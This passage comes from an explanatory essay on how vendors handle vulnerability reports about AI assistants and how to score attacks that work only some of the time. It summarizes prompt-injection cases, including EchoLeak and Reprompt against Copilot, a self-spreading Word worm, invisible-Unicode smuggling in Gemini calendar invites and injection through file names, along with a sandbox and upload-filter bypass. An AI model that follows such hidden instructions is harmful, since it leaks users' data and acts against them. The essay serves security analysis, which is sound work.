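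Most of the deployed products that Yang and colleagues tested leaked their prompts, so leakage isn't rare. The two results are compatible because the advisories exclude most leaks, for at least three reasons. A vendor that says a leak isn't a vulnerability has no reason to publish an advisory about it. GitHub's database covers packages that people install, whereas Yang and colleagues tested online services. And the prompts built into an open-source package are already public, so it can leak only the prompts that its users add.

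The labellers could also reasonably have classified a leak under another heading, such as sensitive information disclosure if an advisory described a prompt that revealed a key. Shifat and colleagues say the count of zero may reflect what people report rather than an absence of risk. It is good evidence that open-source maintainers seldom publish leaks as vulnerabilities, though it gives no reason to think leaks are harmless.

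### What Microsoft fixed and what it refused

EchoLeak clearly meets all the tests. The attacker was an outsider, the data belonged to the victim, and the victim didn't have to click anything. The flaw was also in a product that could be repaired, Microsoft 365 Copilot. Microsoft describes the attack as a multi-stage "cross-prompt injection", its name for indirect injection, and says it has fixed the flaw. Under the current severity table, a flaw of this kind would be rated Critical.

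According to TecnetOne, a security company, security engineer John Russell reported four issues in Copilot, and Microsoft replied that they didn't meet its criteria. One was that direct or indirect prompt injection could expose the system prompt. HackingPassion lists two others: encoding a file as text could get it past Copilot's upload restrictions, and a user could run commands inside Copilot's sandbox, the isolated space where it executes code.

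Microsoft's refusal is consistent with its rules, which don't count system prompt extraction as a vulnerability. Sandboxes are meant for running code, so running commands in one harms nobody else as long as the sandbox holds. Russell's case is strongest for the uploads. If a user can encode a file of a type Copilot rejects and upload it anyway, Microsoft's restriction has failed. That bypass crosses a security boundary if the restriction protects Microsoft's systems from dangerous files, but it is harmless if the restriction only keeps out formats Copilot can't read.

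About a week after Russell published, Microsoft patched a different attack on Copilot, known as Reprompt. If a victim clicked one link, the attacker's server could keep sending Copilot questions, even after the victim had closed it, about recent files, past conversations and anything else in the account that Copilot could reach. In August 2026, TechRadar's *Experts manage to hack Microsoft Copilot* reported another accepted case, CoSnitch, in which malicious links and planted memories could make Copilot leak sensitive data. CoSnitch was assigned CVE-2026-24301, and Microsoft patched it on its own servers. Both accepted attacks let an outsider get a victim's data, while the known details of Russell's reports don't include a victim.

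A vendor can accept a report without fully fixing the flaw. *Context Collapse, Part 3* (2026), a post by Håkon Måløy on the blog En Klype Salt, describes hidden instructions in a Word document that make Copilot alter any report it writes from that document. Copilot also copies the instructions into the new file, which can then infect the next one. Greshake and colleagues had described an email version of this in 2023. Microsoft worked with Måløy for 144 days, an initial 90 plus two extensions. Constantin (2026), in *Microsoft Copilot’s ‘Word worm’ still works 144 days after disclosure*, reports that Microsoft issued two fixes but that neither closed the underlying flaw.

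### A meeting with an invisible title

In 2025, Google had to decide whether text that people can't see is a security flaw. Viktor Markopoulos of the security company FireTail found that Google's assistant, Gemini, reads certain invisible Unicode characters, a trick called ASCII smuggling. *ASCII Smuggling in Google Gemini*, which Markopoulos wrote under the name vict0ni, gives the example of a calendar invitation whose title looks like "Meeting" to the recipient. Gemini also takes in the hidden characters when it reads the event aloud, and the attacker can use them to pose as somebody else.

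Google declined to fix the Gemini vulnerability. BGR's *Google Has No Plans To Fix This Terrifying Gemini Security Vulnerability* quotes the company's view that the attack "can only result in social engineering", meaning it works by deceiving a person. TechRadar's *Google says it won't fix this potentially concerning Gemini security issue* adds that Google regards the issue as the user's responsibility.

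This argument has some merit. In the calendar example, Gemini sends no data to the attacker and takes no action, and the user still has to believe the false details and act on them. If the hidden characters contain only a false name, the attack isn't a prompt injection under the narrow definition, because the model has only read out false text.

The usual advice against social engineering is to look carefully, which doesn't help when the text is invisible. Gemini reads text in the invitation that the user can't see, and that is a defect in how the product handles its input, whatever the hidden text contains. The defect can evidently be fixed, since FireTail found that ChatGPT, Copilot and Claude resisted the trick, though DeepSeek and Grok did not. Markopoulos has the better argument on whether the product needs fixing, and Google has the better argument on how much harm the example does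 by itself. The harm would be greater if the assistant could act on the hidden text without asking.

Other bodies don't have to accept a vendor's decision. *Google Gemini AI Vulnerable to ASCII Smuggling Attacks, No Fix Planned* (2025), an entry in the OECD's monitor of AI incidents and hazards, calls the problem a vulnerability. However, an AI system wrote the summary, and the OECD says such entries don't represent its official views.

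### Refusals that settle nothing

A closed report doesn't always mean that the vendor has considered the problem. PromptArmor, a security company, found that the page where developers view logs on OpenAI's platform displayed models' answers unsafely. An attacker who had planted text in an application's data could use this to steal private information. PromptArmor's *OpenAI API Logs* says that the report was closed as "Not applicable" after four follow-ups. OpenAI hadn't seen the report because Bugcrowd, a contractor that sorts reports, had handled it. After PromptArmor published its findings, OpenAI confirmed the flaw and began fixing it.

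Tenable's *Github Copilot Chat Prompt Injection via Filename* describes how a file's name could carry instructions to a coding assistant. The vendor replied that this wasn't a security issue because programmers can use a feature called Workspace Trust to restrict what the editor does in folders they don't trust. That boundary is reasonable if people use the feature as intended, but a programmer may trust a folder enough to open it without wanting an agent to follow instructions in its file names.

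PointGuard AI's *AI Security Incident Tracker* describes a rejected report that is harder to reconcile with OpenAI's published rules. Hidden instructions in a public repository got ChatGPT to plant a program in a private one, where the program stole a test secret without the user's approval. According to the tracker, OpenAI closed the report as out of scope. OpenAI's safety programme covers third-party attacks that steal secrets, provided they work often enough. The tracker's entry is a few lines long, gives no reason for the decision, and comes from a company that sells AI security, so it can't show whether OpenAI made a mistake.

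These cases are a reason not to use a vendor's decision as the label in a dataset. It is better to record the decision, its date and the stated reason in a separate field.

### Scoring an attack that sometimes works

Software companies usually rate vulnerabilities with the Common Vulnerability Scoring System (CVSS), which gives a score from 0 to 10. In version 3.1, which is still widely used, the assessor picks from a short list of options for each of eight properties. One of these, attack complexity, is either low or high, and neither option corresponds to an attack that works 3% of the time. A flaw that lets anyone on the internet read all of a system's confidential data, without logging in and without the victim doing anything, scores 7.5 if the complexity is low and 5.9 if it is high.

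An assessor could treat the model's randomness as high complexity, because the attacker doesn't control it. Another could reasonably call the complexity low, because the attacker only has to send the same email again. If an attack works with probability p on each independent attempt, the chance of at least one success in n attempts is

1 − (1 − p)ⁿ

If each email has a 50% chance of success, five emails give a 97% chance that at least one succeeds. If each has a 1% chance, it takes about 300 emails to reach 95%, which costs a spammer almost nothing. The difference between the two rates matters much more if a failed attempt would alert the victim. The success rate therefore means little without the number of attempts an attacker can make, and the base score includes neither.

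Low success rates also make reports hard to check. If an attack works once in a hundred times and a vendor's staff try it 20 times, there is an 82% chance that it will fail every time. Brown and Jaycox say that Google's staff then can't tell whether they have made a mistake, the report is wrong, or they need to keep trying. Closely related models can also respond differently, and a problem can disappear and come back as Google adjusts a model. In its first year, Google's scheme received more than 140 reports about generative AI, and about one in six led to a change in a product. That was close to the rate for Google's reward scheme as a whole, so AI reports weren't unusually likely to fail despite these difficulties.

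OpenAI's 50% rule gives its staff a clear standard, but a short test can easily misclassify an attack. In ten attempts, an attack with a true success rate of 40% has a 37% chance of working at least five times, and one with a true rate of 60% has a 17% chance of working fewer than five times. The rule also excludes attacks that could do a lot of damage when used against many people. An injection that works on one agent in a hundred would fail OpenAI's test, but if an attacker sent it to 10,000 people with similar agents, about 100 would become victims.

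Several groups are trying to adapt severity scores to AI. OWASP's *Artificial Intelligence Vulnerability Scoring System (AIVSS)* extends traditional security scoring to AI systems, especially language models. Resilient Cyber's *Do We Need a CVSS for AI Jailbreaks?* notes that Anthropic explicitly modelled its proposed severity scale for jailbreaks on CVSS. A single score makes it easier to decide what to fix first, but any scale based on CVSS will have the same difficulty with attacks that work only some of the time unless it adds a measure of reliability. Until then, a report can state next to the score how many times the attack worked, in how many attempts, on which version of the model and on what date.
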